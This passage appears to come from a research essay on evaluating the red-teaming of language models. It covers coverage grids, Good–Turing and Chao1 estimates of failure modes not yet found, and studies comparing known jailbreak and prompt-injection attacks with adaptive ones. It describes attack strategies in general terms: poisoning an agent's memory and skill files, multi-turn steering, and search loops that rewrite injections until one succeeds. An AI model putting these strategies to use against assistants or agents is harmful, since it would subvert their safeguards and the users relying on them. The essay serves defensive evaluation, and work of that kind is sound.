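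Diversity scores for the same method can also differ greatly between studies. *OpenRT* (2026), which compares many attack methods, gives Rainbow Teaming a score below 0.001 and reports that its prompts for different requests were virtually identical. PAIR scores 0.787, which reverses the order that Samvelyan and colleagues found. Both results may be correct, since the studies used different set-ups and probably different measures, but the scores evidently depend on more than the method itself.

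Wang and colleagues replace text distance with a grid of 14 risks and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. They train four attackers, assign each some of the styles, and reward a prompt for being harmful in the intended cell. They measure coverage as above and a "QD-Score", the sum of the harmfulness scores of the best attack in each cell. They report improvements of about 28 percent in coverage and 26 percent in QD-Score over earlier training methods.

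This does reward the attacker for changing its strategy when the style labels are right. But a language model assigns those labels, and its instructions require it to choose exactly one of the eleven styles, even when an attack fits none of them. One of the eleven, "straightforward request", is a plain harmful question with no technique, so a team could fill 14 cells without using a jailbreak.

A full grid can also be much less varied than it appears. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming without the step that discards close rewrites, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the program reused very effective prompts in several cells. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Jailbreak-Zero* that a red team can maximise coverage with one highly effective strategy while its diversity falls.

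### The thirteenth strategy

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) shows how well a grid can work and what it leaves out. It tests assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep files of instructions, memories and installed skills from one task to the next. Some attacks try to plant malicious instructions in these files ("inject"), and others test whether instructions already planted there cause harm ("trigger").

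The grid combines 9 risk categories, such as stealing credentials, with 12 attack strategies, such as confusing the agent about which account it is using, to give 108 pairings. The system gives a language model a pairing, and the model writes a user's task, an attack, and the files and web pages the test needs. Periodically, the system counts the successful attacks for each pairing and summarises recurring patterns, then instructs the model to favour neglected pairings and avoid those patterns.

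The first 500 successful attacks covered all 9 risks and all 12 strategies. They also covered more than 95 of the 108 risk-strategy pairings for trigger attacks and more than 65 for inject attacks. This is good coverage, and each successful attack cost no more than ten cents. Li and colleagues had defined all 12 strategies before the search began, so the result shows that the generator could find working examples of each strategy, not that it discovered 12 new ones.

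Suppose one of the 500 attacks worked through a thirteenth strategy that nobody had thought of. If the generator had been told to use account confusion, the system would file the attack under account confusion. The system's quality checks test whether the agent will encounter the attack, whether success is measurable and whether the attack works. They don't test whether it works through the assigned strategy, so the report would still show 12 strategies out of 12.

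A MAP-Elites grid might discard an attack of an unknown kind. Each cell in Rainbow Teaming's grid holds one prompt, so the program would drop the new attack if the familiar one in that cell drew a more harmful response. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed in advance and suggest discovering them automatically in future work. *CoFiBreak* has the same limitation, because new strategies can't be added to its list during training.

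Recognising the thirteenth strategy would lower the coverage figure. If a team has filled all 108 cells and then adds a row for the new strategy, the grid grows to 117 cells. The discovery fills only one of the nine new cells, so coverage drops from 100 percent to 93 percent. A team that reports only coverage therefore has a small incentive not to add new strategies to its list.

A better record would include a row for unknown strategies, like the "unknown" class in the previous section, and would label each attack after it succeeds instead of relying on the instruction that produced it. Adding more named strategies is not enough. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compares a multi-turn attack that always follows one broad strategy with one that draws on a prepared list of strategies, and concludes that exposing distinct failure modes matters more than the number of named strategies.

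### What coverage is good for

Coverage is still a useful measure because, unlike novelty, it shows which problems a team knows about but hasn't tested.

Red teams need to know this because unguided attackers repeat what works. Li and colleagues write that an unguided generator tends to return to a few familiar pairings of risk and strategy, much as the attackers trained by plain reinforcement learning kept returning to similar prompts. A grid of risks and strategies makes the repetition visible and gives the program other pairings to try.

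Areas that a red team neglects can contain serious weaknesses. When Li and colleagues tested NemoClaw, an agent designed with security in mind, inject attacks succeeded 48.7 percent of the time overall, but 83.3 percent of the time when they aimed to delete or damage files. A red team that never tried destructive attacks would have thought the agent considerably safer than it was, yet finding this weakness required no new technique.

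An empty cell may mean that attacks failed there or that the red team never tried any. Trigger attacks had more than 95 pairings and inject attacks had more than 65, probably because inject attacks are harder. After 1,500 generated samples, the success rate was 20.1 percent for inject attacks and 46.1 percent for trigger attacks. Red teams should publish the number of attempts as well as successes in each cell, so that readers can distinguish failed attacks from untried ones.

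A filled cell can be just as ambiguous when one lucky success is enough to fill it. In Hu and colleagues' grid, which pairs 14 safety policies with 8 languages, a pairing counts as covered only if 10,000 generated prompts include more than 1,000 distinct successes. They count a successful prompt as distinct if its overlap in word pairs with every earlier success is below one third, because they consider small edits to a working prompt insufficient to identify new risks. This rule removes near-copies, but it would still count the cashier story at the start of this section as distinct from the bank clerk story.

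## Estimating how many failure modes remain undiscovered

Coverage depends on a list of categories, so it can't count failure modes that nobody has listed. A discovery curve, which needs no such list, plots the number of distinct failure modes a red team has found against its number of attempts or successes. In an invented example, 400 of a team's 4,000 attempts succeed. The first 100 successes reveal 16 failure modes, and the totals after 200, 300 and 400 successes are 22, 26 and 30. The curve flattens because later successes more often exploit weaknesses that the team has already found.

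The team wants to know the slope at the end of the curve and the curve's eventual height. The slope, measured per successful attack, is the missing mass, which is the probability that the next finding belongs to a class not yet seen. The eventual height is the number of failure modes the team would find if it kept testing in the same way forever.

### Software testing as the discovery of species

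Ecologists who trap insects in a rainforest also have to estimate how much they haven't found. A few species fill the traps, many turn up once or twice, and others don't turn up at all. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied ecologists' statistics to fuzzing. He treats each test input as a trapped insect, and what the program does with the input as its species. His main hypothesis is that the rare species in a sample hold almost all the information about the species still missing. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't been caught yet.

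Böhme illustrates this with a run of the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. Here, each path through the program's code counts as a species.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
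| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |

The estimated chance of finding a new path had fallen by about 90%, but a tester who looked only at the time since the last new path would have thought that discoveries were speeding up.

AFL found no crashes. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the chance of finding any new species is also an upper limit on the chance of finding a crash. A red team that found no failures could use the same method by sorting all the model's responses into kinds, including the harmless ones, and counting the kinds that appeared only once. The limit would probably be well above the true chance of a failure, because most new kinds of response would be harmless too.

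### The chance that the next success is new

The estimate in the last row of the table is the Good–Turing estimate. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented such estimators during their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma ciphers. If *f*₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once in a sample of *n*, the estimated missing mass is

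$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This works because a success picked at random from the red team's 400 can be treated as if it hadn't happened yet. It would be a discovery only if none of the other 399 had the same failure mode. If 12 of the 30 modes appear exactly once, then 12 of the 400 successes would have been discoveries, and the estimate is 12/400, or 3 percent.

The algebra gives the same answer. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that a success belongs to failure mode *i*. The team misses this mode *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

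$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

The mode appears exactly once with probability *npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all modes and dividing by *n* gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The two expressions differ only in the exponent, so the Good–Turing estimate is exactly right on average for a sample with one fewer success. The resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

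At 3 percent, the team should expect about 33 more successes before it finds another failure mode. Since one attempt in ten succeeds, that means about 330 more attempts.

A single estimate can still be well off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error is a little over 0.6/*n*. For 400 successes, this is a typical error of about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The example is not a worst case, though. If 5 of the modes appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 5 percent for the missing mass.

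### The total number of failure modes

The statistician Anne Chao published an estimate of the total number of classes in 1984, now called Chao1. It needs only the number of classes seen so far, *S*, and the numbers seen once and twice:

$$\hat{S}_{\text{total}} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The example gives 30 + 12²/(2 × 5), or about 44 failure modes, so the team has missed about 14. Together, these would account for 3 percent of the team's successful attacks, or about one success in 500 each on average.

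Chao1 estimates a minimum. As *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012) notes, Chao found that her formula was a lower bound, and the reason is fairly simple. Let *f*₀ be the number of unseen modes. When each mode is rare, the expected counts are approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[f_0] = \sum_i (1-p_i)^n \qquad \mathbb{E}[f_1] \approx \sum_i np_i(1-p_i)^n \qquad 2\,\mathbb{E}[f_2] \approx \sum_i (np_i)^2(1-p_i)^n$$

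The square of the middle sum can't exceed the product of the other two, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so *f*₀ must be at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) on average. The bound is exact when all modes are equally common. If there are also many extremely rare modes, which is quite plausible for AI models, the true total could be far higher than 44.

The estimate is also imprecise because it depends on small counts. The usual 95 percent interval for these data runs from about 34 to 85 modes.

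The two estimates can also be combined to extend the discovery curve. With *f̂*₀ as the estimated number of unseen modes, the expected total after *m* more successes is

$$\hat{S}(n+m) = S + \hat{f}_0\left[1-\left(1-\frac{f_1}{n\hat{f}_0+f_1}\right)^m\right]$$

Another 400 successes would double the sample and should reveal about 8 of the 14 missing modes. Böhme cites advice from ecology not to extrapolate beyond twice the original sample size.

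Neither estimate accounts for severity, so the 14 undiscovered modes might all be trivial or might include the model's most dangerous weakness.

### The same data counted by wording

These estimates depend on what the team counts as a class. Suppose it counts exact wordings instead of failure modes, and 380 of its 400 successful prompts have a wording that appears only once. The missing mass is now 380/400, or 95 percent. If the other 20 prompts are ten wordings used twice each, Chao1 gives a total of 7,610 wordings.

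Both answers are correct, because the next successful prompt will almost certainly use new wording to exploit a known weakness. A report that says only "we estimate that 95 percent of vulnerabilities remain undiscovered" would alarm readers needlessly, so the report has to state which level of novelty the estimate refers to. Very fine clusters, like the 5,688 that Jiang and colleagues drew from user conversations, would give figures closer to the wording count.

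Labelling mistakes distort these estimates more than they distort most statistics, because they tend to create modes with only one example. Suppose 4 of the 12 modes seen once are really misfiled examples of common modes. There are then 26 modes, 8 of them seen once, so the missing mass falls from 3 to 2 percent and Chao1 falls from 44 to 32. Four wrong labels out of 400 added twelve failure modes to the estimate. A false alarm by the judge can have the same effect, since a garbled response may not resemble anything else in the log. The team should therefore check by hand every mode seen once or twice, which is a small job.

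### When red teamers repeat, share and adapt

Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that each success is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Red teamers don't work like that.

A careful tester who finds a new failure mode will try a variant to check that the success wasn't a fluke. If the team does this once for each of the 12 modes seen once, and every variant works, all 12 will have appeared twice. No mode will have appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass will be zero and Chao1 will give exactly 30, the number of modes already found. Both estimates will then imply that no modes remain undiscovered, even though the team has learned nothing about undiscovered modes. Sharing has a similar effect. When one tester posts a working attack in the team's chat and four colleagues try it, a rare mode looks common in the log. Teams should mark such follow-ups in the log and leave them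 out of the count.

Attackers that avoid repetition cause the opposite error. If an automated attacker with a very strong diversity reward finds each of 30 failure modes exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 100 percent, even if no others exist.

The distribution also changes when someone has a good idea. Böhme saw something like this with AFL, which keeps the inputs that reach new code and makes further inputs from them. Ten minutes into a run, AFL had covered 70.5 percent of one program's statements. Böhme's extrapolation predicted 71.7 percent after 15 minutes, but AFL reached 83.3 percent. Most of his other forecasts for that program were within a percentage point.

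The estimates of the total number of paths also changed with time. The counts after 12 hours imply about 6,370 paths, and those after 24 hours imply about 5,200. AFL had found 5,392 after a week, so the second estimate was too low, and the first was probably too high, even though Chao1 is supposed to give a lower bound.

Even with perfect sampling, the estimates would apply only to attacks that this team might produce with its current way of working. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers, whose statistics hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A team that writes only in English could reach a missing mass of nearly zero without finding a weakness in another language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the make-up of a red team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change which risks it covers. Changing any of these would also change the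 total that Chao1 estimates.

### Dependent samples in software testing

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, addresses one kind of dependence. One run of a program passes through many blocks of code, and it can reach some blocks only through others. In the paper's illustration, the hundredth run enters a long stretch of new code, and the number of blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 runs gives 10.21, which can't be a probability.

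Their solution is to count the runs that contain at least one block no other run reached, instead of counting the blocks themselves. In the illustration, 3 out of 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3 percent.

This worked well on eight real programs when the fuzzer generated its inputs independently. The median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. In one 24-hour session on the font library Freetype2, 425 blocks of code had been reached exactly once, but they came from only 59 runs. The fuzzer then made as many runs again as in the whole session, and 58 of these new runs reached new code.

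Red teams can use this correction when a single attack exposes several failure modes. If the 12 modes seen once came from only 7 conversations, the chance that the next successful attack reveals something new is about 7/400, or 1.75 percent, rather than 3 percent.

But the correction doesn't account for testers who learn from earlier attempts. Lee and Böhme separately tested three estimators designed or modified for this problem, using fuzzers that adapt as AFL does, and all three did badly. The best was typically about 30 times too high. Another was typically about 2,600 times too low, which is worse because it would lead a tester to stop too early. In 2018, Böhme had reported reasonably low bias for AFL on six programs despite its adaptation. Given the newer evidence, the 3 percent figure is a rough guide at best for a red team that adapts freely.

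### Counting testers instead of attempts

A red team can avoid part of the problem by treating each tester as one sample, much as Kaur treats a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. The estimate then depends on how many testers found each failure mode, regardless of how often each tester repeated an attack.

Suppose 20 testers work separately and find 30 failure modes between them, of which 15 were found by only one tester and 6 by exactly two. A twenty-first tester should add about 15/20, or 0.75, new modes. The matching version of Chao1 estimates about 48 modes in total. These estimates require that the testers don't share notes and that the next tester comes from the same pool. AI testers may need extra care, because when *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* ran 50 language models ten times each on 50 known software vulnerabilities, the results of repeated runs varied more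 than a simple model of independent trials predicts.

With only two teams, the method is called capture–recapture. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. If team A finds 20 failure modes, team B finds 18 and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18/12, or 30. In software engineering, a 1993 paper cited in a 2015 column in USENIX's magazine used the method to estimate how many design flaws parallel reviews had missed.

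Dependence between the teams is again the weak point. If both read the same jailbreak forum, they will find more of the same failure modes, which lowers the estimate. If 15 of the modes had been on both lists, the estimate would have fallen to 24.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how badly such estimates can fail when the sources miss the same things. Theodoro used overlapping logs to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from all of them. When he combined the agents' activity logs with a record of the system's final state, the 95 percent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. When he used only two activity logs, which lost records in the same outages, it did so in only 10. His simulations also produced wrong estimates with narrow intervals, which would give a user no warning. He concludes that the only way to check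 whether the conditions for a reliable count hold is to review how the logs work. For red teams, the equivalent is to ask what the testers have read and who they have talked to.

### No published estimates for jailbreaks

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a Good–Turing or Chao1 estimate for jailbreak data. The nearest direct use is probably VSAT, a 2026 preprint that Theodoro cites. It uses capture–recapture to estimate how complete language models' security audits of web applications are.

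AI researchers do know these statistics. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses Good–Turing in its mathematical analysis of why language models make things up. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system that searches for prompt injections, uses a different measure from ecology, the Gini–Simpson index, to show whether a few categories dominate the confirmed findings. The index is calculated from the sum of each category's squared share of those findings, so rare categories barely affect it. A failure mode that accounts for one of 400 successes adds only 1/160,000 to the sum, but these rare modes are the ones that provide information about what remains undiscovered.

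*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports unique vulnerabilities per unit of time, which comes close to a discovery curve. However, this rate is an average over the whole exercise. The rate at the end, which would show whether it was worth continuing, could be much lower.

The missing estimates would take little work to produce. A team that has already sorted its successes into failure modes needs only to publish how many modes appeared once, twice and so on, along with the number of successes and its rule for follow-ups.

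### Choosing who should search next

Good–Turing can also help a team decide which tester or tool to use next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) studies how to find as many different interesting items as possible by sending requests to several "experts", each of which returns items at random. Its algorithm uses Good–Turing to estimate, separately for each expert, the chance that the next request will produce something new.

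The table below shows how this might look for the 4,000 attempts in the example. The fourth column counts the failure modes that appeared only once in the whole exercise, each credited to whoever found it.

| | Attempts | Successes | Modes seen once | Chance that the next attempt finds a new mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Student testers | 800 | 80 | 5 | 0.6% |
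| Outside expert | 200 | 20 | 4 | 2% |

All three have a success rate of 10 percent, but an attempt by the expert is 20 times as likely to reveal a new failure mode as one by the automated attacker. The expert's figure is based on only four modes, so it's fairly uncertain.

Accounting for cost can reverse the order. If an automated attempt costs 10 cents and an expert's attempt costs 20 dollars, the next discovery would cost about 100 dollars with the automated attacker and 1,000 dollars with the expert. The team should update these figures as testing continues, because new discoveries will decline at a different rate for each source.

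### Forecasts for known kinds of attack

Other researchers forecast how often attacks of a known kind will succeed when attackers make many more attempts. This is different from estimating how many failure modes remain undiscovered, though the two can sound similar. If a red team uses a single role-play technique, its success rate may climb from 20 percent with one try per request to 90 percent with a thousand, but its discovery curve, counted by technique, stays at one.

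Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the success rate at a large number of tries *N* from a smaller number *n*. Their method, SABER, allows for the fact that some requests are much easier to get answered than others. It describes the spread of success probabilities across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. The main formula needs only the first:

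$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, if an attack succeeds on 80 percent of requests within 100 tries and *α* is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1⁰·⁴, or 92 percent.

The team tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. Forecasts for 1,000 tries, based on 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points because it treated each request's observed success rate as the true rate, and so assumed that a request with no successes in 100 tries would never succeed. Feng and colleagues warn that *α* and *β* describe one combination of requests, attacker, model and judge, so a new technique would need its own measurements.

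Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look at the most effective prompts instead of the average. Almost every prompt has some chance of drawing a given harmful output, even if the chance is tiny. They measure this chance, *p*, for a sample of prompts and keep the ten highest values. They then convert each to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line:

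$$\log(\text{share of prompts scoring at least }\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Extending the line gives a forecast for the best prompt in a much larger set. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of their misuse tests. Both sets of prompts came from the same generator. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the model, though they say real attackers may do so.

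They also used the forecasts to choose between two AI models as red teamers, a cheap one that could write many prompts and an expensive one that could write fewer. The better model was the one more likely to write the single most effective prompt for a known harm. The forecast picked it in 63 percent of 223 settings, against 54 percent for always making the more common choice, and in 79 percent of the settings where the difference was more than a hundredfold. A team looking for new failure modes might well need the other model, because this test covers only known harms.

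## Experiments comparing known attacks with attacks made for the target

A discovery curve shows whether a red team is still finding new failure modes, but not how much a developer misses by testing only known attacks. Several experiments measure this directly by comparing the success rates of known attacks and adaptive attacks on the same system. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or adjusts for a particular system.

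Adaptive attacks usually succeed far more often than known attacks. The attackers may have found a new technique, but they may also have had more attempts or more turns of conversation, or adapted a known technique to the target. Most of the experiments don't show which of these explains the difference, and only a new technique would add to the reference library.

### People with thirty minutes each

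*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) tested four methods of making Llama 3 8B refuse harmful requests more reliably, using 240 requests from the public benchmark HarmBench. Up to three experienced red teamers tried each request in turn, each with 30 minutes and no access to the others' notes. At least one other person and GPT-4o then had to confirm each success. For comparison, the team ran six published automated attacks at their default settings.

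| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (its developers' figure) | 0% (its developers' figure) | 70.4% |

The paper's abstract summarises these results as success rates above 70 percent against defences with reported rates in the single digits. That is true of LAT and CYGNET, but human attackers reached only 52 percent against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks.

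The people had several advantages over the automated attacks. They could hold a conversation, while every automated attack had a single turn, and Li, Han and colleagues found that 92 percent of the people's successes took more than one turn. The people could also react to each response, choose among three temperature settings and pass a partial success to a colleague. The study can't separate the effects of these advantages, and the researchers warn against reading it as a one-to-one comparison.

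It doesn't provide much information about novelty either. The red teamers classified each successful attack under one of seven tactics that the company had defined during earlier commercial work. One of these tactics, simply asking for the harmful output, worked against all four defences.

Later studies looked at the effect of the number of turns. *M2S* (2025) converts multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts and reports that these combine the effectiveness of long conversations with the efficiency of short ones. If so, some of the human attackers' advantage came from what they wrote, not from the number of turns. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations worked better than single prompts on the same harmful goals, but a separate automated tool wrote the single prompts, so the comparison changed both the attacker and the number of turns.

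*MT-JailBench* has tighter controls. It ran five multi-turn attacks with their original limits, up to 50 exchanges with the target, and again with at most 10. On GPT-5, the lower limit reduced the success rate of an attack called Chain of Attack from 81 to 46 percent. Crescendo, which gradually steers an innocent conversation towards the attacker's goal, stayed at about 25 percent. With the lower limit and three judges required to agree, Chain of Attack fell to 11 percent and Crescendo rose from last place to second. Much of Chain of Attack's original lead over Crescendo had come from extra exchanges and a lenient judge.

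### From 11 to 81 percent

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared existing attacks with newly written ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the institute's tests of agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known prompt injections much better than its predecessor had. The tests used AgentDojo, an open-source simulation in which an agent encounters a prompt injection while doing office work, travel booking or banking tasks.

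Red teamers from the American institute and its British counterpart wrote new attacks using a random subset of the office tasks, then tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time and the strongest new one 81 percent. The new attacks also worked in the other three AgentDojo environments.

Setting tasks aside rules out the possibility that the attacks work only on the tasks their writers practised on. Repeated tries during the test probably don't explain the jump either, since AgentDojo scores an attack on one attempt. In a separate test on five malicious tasks, CAISI found that 25 tries raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent.

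The comparison still doesn't separate effort from novelty. The red teamers could try many drafts on this model and keep the best, and CAISI doesn't report how many they tried. It calls the attacks novel but doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether the 81 percent came from a new technique or from an old one tailored well to this model.

### Twelve defences and no new strategy

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The defences included special prompts, extra training, filters and hidden checks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most.

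The main automated attack on agents was a search in which a language model wrote injections, a critic model scored the agent's responses, and the first model revised the most promising injections. The search used up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The baseline was a single fixed template that comes with AgentDojo.

The team also ran both attacks on models with no added defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template succeeded in 30 percent of scenarios and the search in 100 percent. With Spotlighting, a defence that uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, the template succeeded in 28 percent and the search in 99 percent. The median successful search took 13 queries without the defence and 14 with it, so the search hardly had to adapt to Spotlighting. Its advantage came from writing a new injection for each scenario and trying again when one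 failed.

Against another defence, MELON, the search reached a 76 percent success rate on Llama 3.3 70B without being told how the defence worked. The rate rose to 95 percent when the attacking model had a full description, so knowing the defence helped, but most of the success didn't depend on it.

Nasr and colleagues write that existing attack ideas were enough when applied adaptively and carefully. Their search tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and disguises, and "at a glance" they noticed no completely new strategy. They inspected the attacks informally and did not label them blind against a library of known techniques and their dates, so they could have missed a subtle new technique. But if they are right, attackers can raise success rates from near zero to over 90 percent without discovering anything new except wording.

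They also held a contest with more than 500 participants. Both the participants and the search attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded on each, while the search succeeded 69 percent of the time. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. Most of the participants' lead over the search therefore seems to come from their number.

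The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack for each of several defences. On a small Qwen model, the average success rates were 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The models and attackers differed from those in the 2025 study, but choosing the best of several fixed attacks shrinks the gap compared with using one template.

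### How much repetition can explain

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, mostly with prompt injections that a browser agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They gave seven agents 1,024 tasks, each with an injection on the page. If the original injection failed, language models revised its wording, formatting or placement based on what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts in all.

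The original injections succeeded on 0.5 to 4 percent of tasks, and the revised ones succeeded on 31 to 95 percent. However, the originals had only one try rather than 64.

The earlier formula for repeated tries, applied to the average one-try success rate, gives the highest average success rate that 64 independent replays could have achieved. They would reach it only if every task were equally easy.

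| Agent's model | Original, one try | Ceiling for 64 replays | Revised, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |

Replaying can't explain the results for the first three models, so the revisions must have helped. The 0.49 percent for GPT-5.5 comes from only five successes, but even at the top of its 95 percent confidence interval, the ceiling would be about 52 percent, still below 65 percent. Replaying could explain the result for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but only if all the tasks were about equally easy. Sonnet 5 stayed far below its ceiling even with the revisions.

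The same calculation doesn't help with some of the 2025 results, such as those for GPT-5 Mini, where the fixed template failed in all 80 scenarios and the search succeeded in 75 percent. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per try would still fail 80 times in a row 45 percent of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 800 tries. Rerunning the template 800 times would have been an easy way to check for a success rate that low.

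Chen and colleagues' result shows that fitting an old attack to a new target can matter a great deal. They did not compare the revised injections with a library of known attacks, so the result does not show whether any of the revisions contained a new technique.

### Published techniques on both sides

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests, using only published attack methods, so a new method can't explain the gap. It counted an attack as successful only if four of five judge models agreed.

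Six fixed ways of disguising a request, including ciphers and role play, succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 0.17 percent of attempts. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which a language model rewrites a prompt in several directions and drops the weak versions, succeeded 8.5 percent of the time. This fiftyfold difference may overstate TAP's advantage, because each disguise counts as an attempt, while a whole TAP search counts as one. The disguises succeeded 80 times, so they worked on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1 percent. Counted by request, TAP's advantage is at least eightfold.

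Franco also tested a known persuasion technique that rewrites each request once and gets no feedback from the target. It succeeded on 3.0 percent of requests against Opus 4.8, 0.4 percent against Fable 5 and 7.6 percent against Fable 5.1. TAP succeeded on 8.8 percent against Fable 5.1, so feedback and search added only about one percentage point on that model. On Fable 5, they raised the rate from 0.4 to 5.0 percent.

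Extra rounds of search produced only about half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models. The rest came at the first step, which can include several prompts. However, in the 500-round campaigns of *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on the model itself lasted 247 to 277 rounds, so a team that stopped after 200 would have reported them as secure.

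### A two-arm design

None of these studies compares, under the same conditions, attackers limited to known techniques with attackers free to invent new ones. Such an experiment would need a library arm, in which attackers may reword, combine and adjust only what is in a reference library with a stated date, and a free arm, in which they may use any technique, including new ones.

The arm using known attacks and the arm making attacks for the target get the same goals, judge, access and temperature settings, and the same limits on queries, turns and working time. The team assigns human testers to arms at random because their skill varies widely. It can also hide which model each tester is attacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 464 people and 13 models in which each model had a random alias for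 each participant. The contest had no fixed-attack arm, so its success rates of 0.5 to 8.5 percent can't be used to compare known attacks with attacks made for the target.

The team should also replay the library attacks unchanged, once and then with the full number of tries. Here is an invented result for 100 goals:

| Run | Goals broken |
|---|---|
| Library attacks unchanged, one try per goal | 6 |
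| Library attacks unchanged, 50 tries per goal | 15 |
| Library arm, 50 tries per goal | 55 |
| Free arm, 50 tries per goal | 63 |

A study that reported only the first and last rows would show a gap of 57 goals. Repetition accounts for 9 of them and fitting known techniques to the target for 40. The freedom to go beyond the library adds at most 8, and even that difference may be due to chance. Suppose the free arm achieved 14 goals that the library arm missed, and the library arm achieved 6 that the free arm missed. If the arms were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 12 percent of the time. The team would need to test more goals to be confident that the free arm was better.

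The number of goals broken doesn't measure how many techniques are new. To count new techniques, the team mixes the successes from both arms and has pairs of people label them blind against the library. The labellers might find that 60 of the free arm's 63 successes used known techniques and the other three all used the same technique, which was missing from the library. That technique is a discovery even if the library arm broke the same three goals in other ways.

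Blind labelling also checks whether the library arm used only techniques from the library. AI attackers can break this limit because their training data covers far more techniques than any library contains. An attacker that learns during the test can also start using outside techniques. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that an automated attacker benefited from continually updating its database of strategies. In the library arm, the team should freeze the database and report any success with an outside technique separately.

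The developer may have trained the target on attacks in the library, so the library should include some attacks published after the target's training data ends, with their results reported separately. If the older attacks succeed 2 percent of the time and the later ones 30 percent, known techniques still work and the model has mostly learned to resist particular examples. A collection with dates, like the one Piet and colleagues built, makes this comparison possible. However, the team has to wait for enough later attacks to appear, and the developer may update its filters in the meantime.

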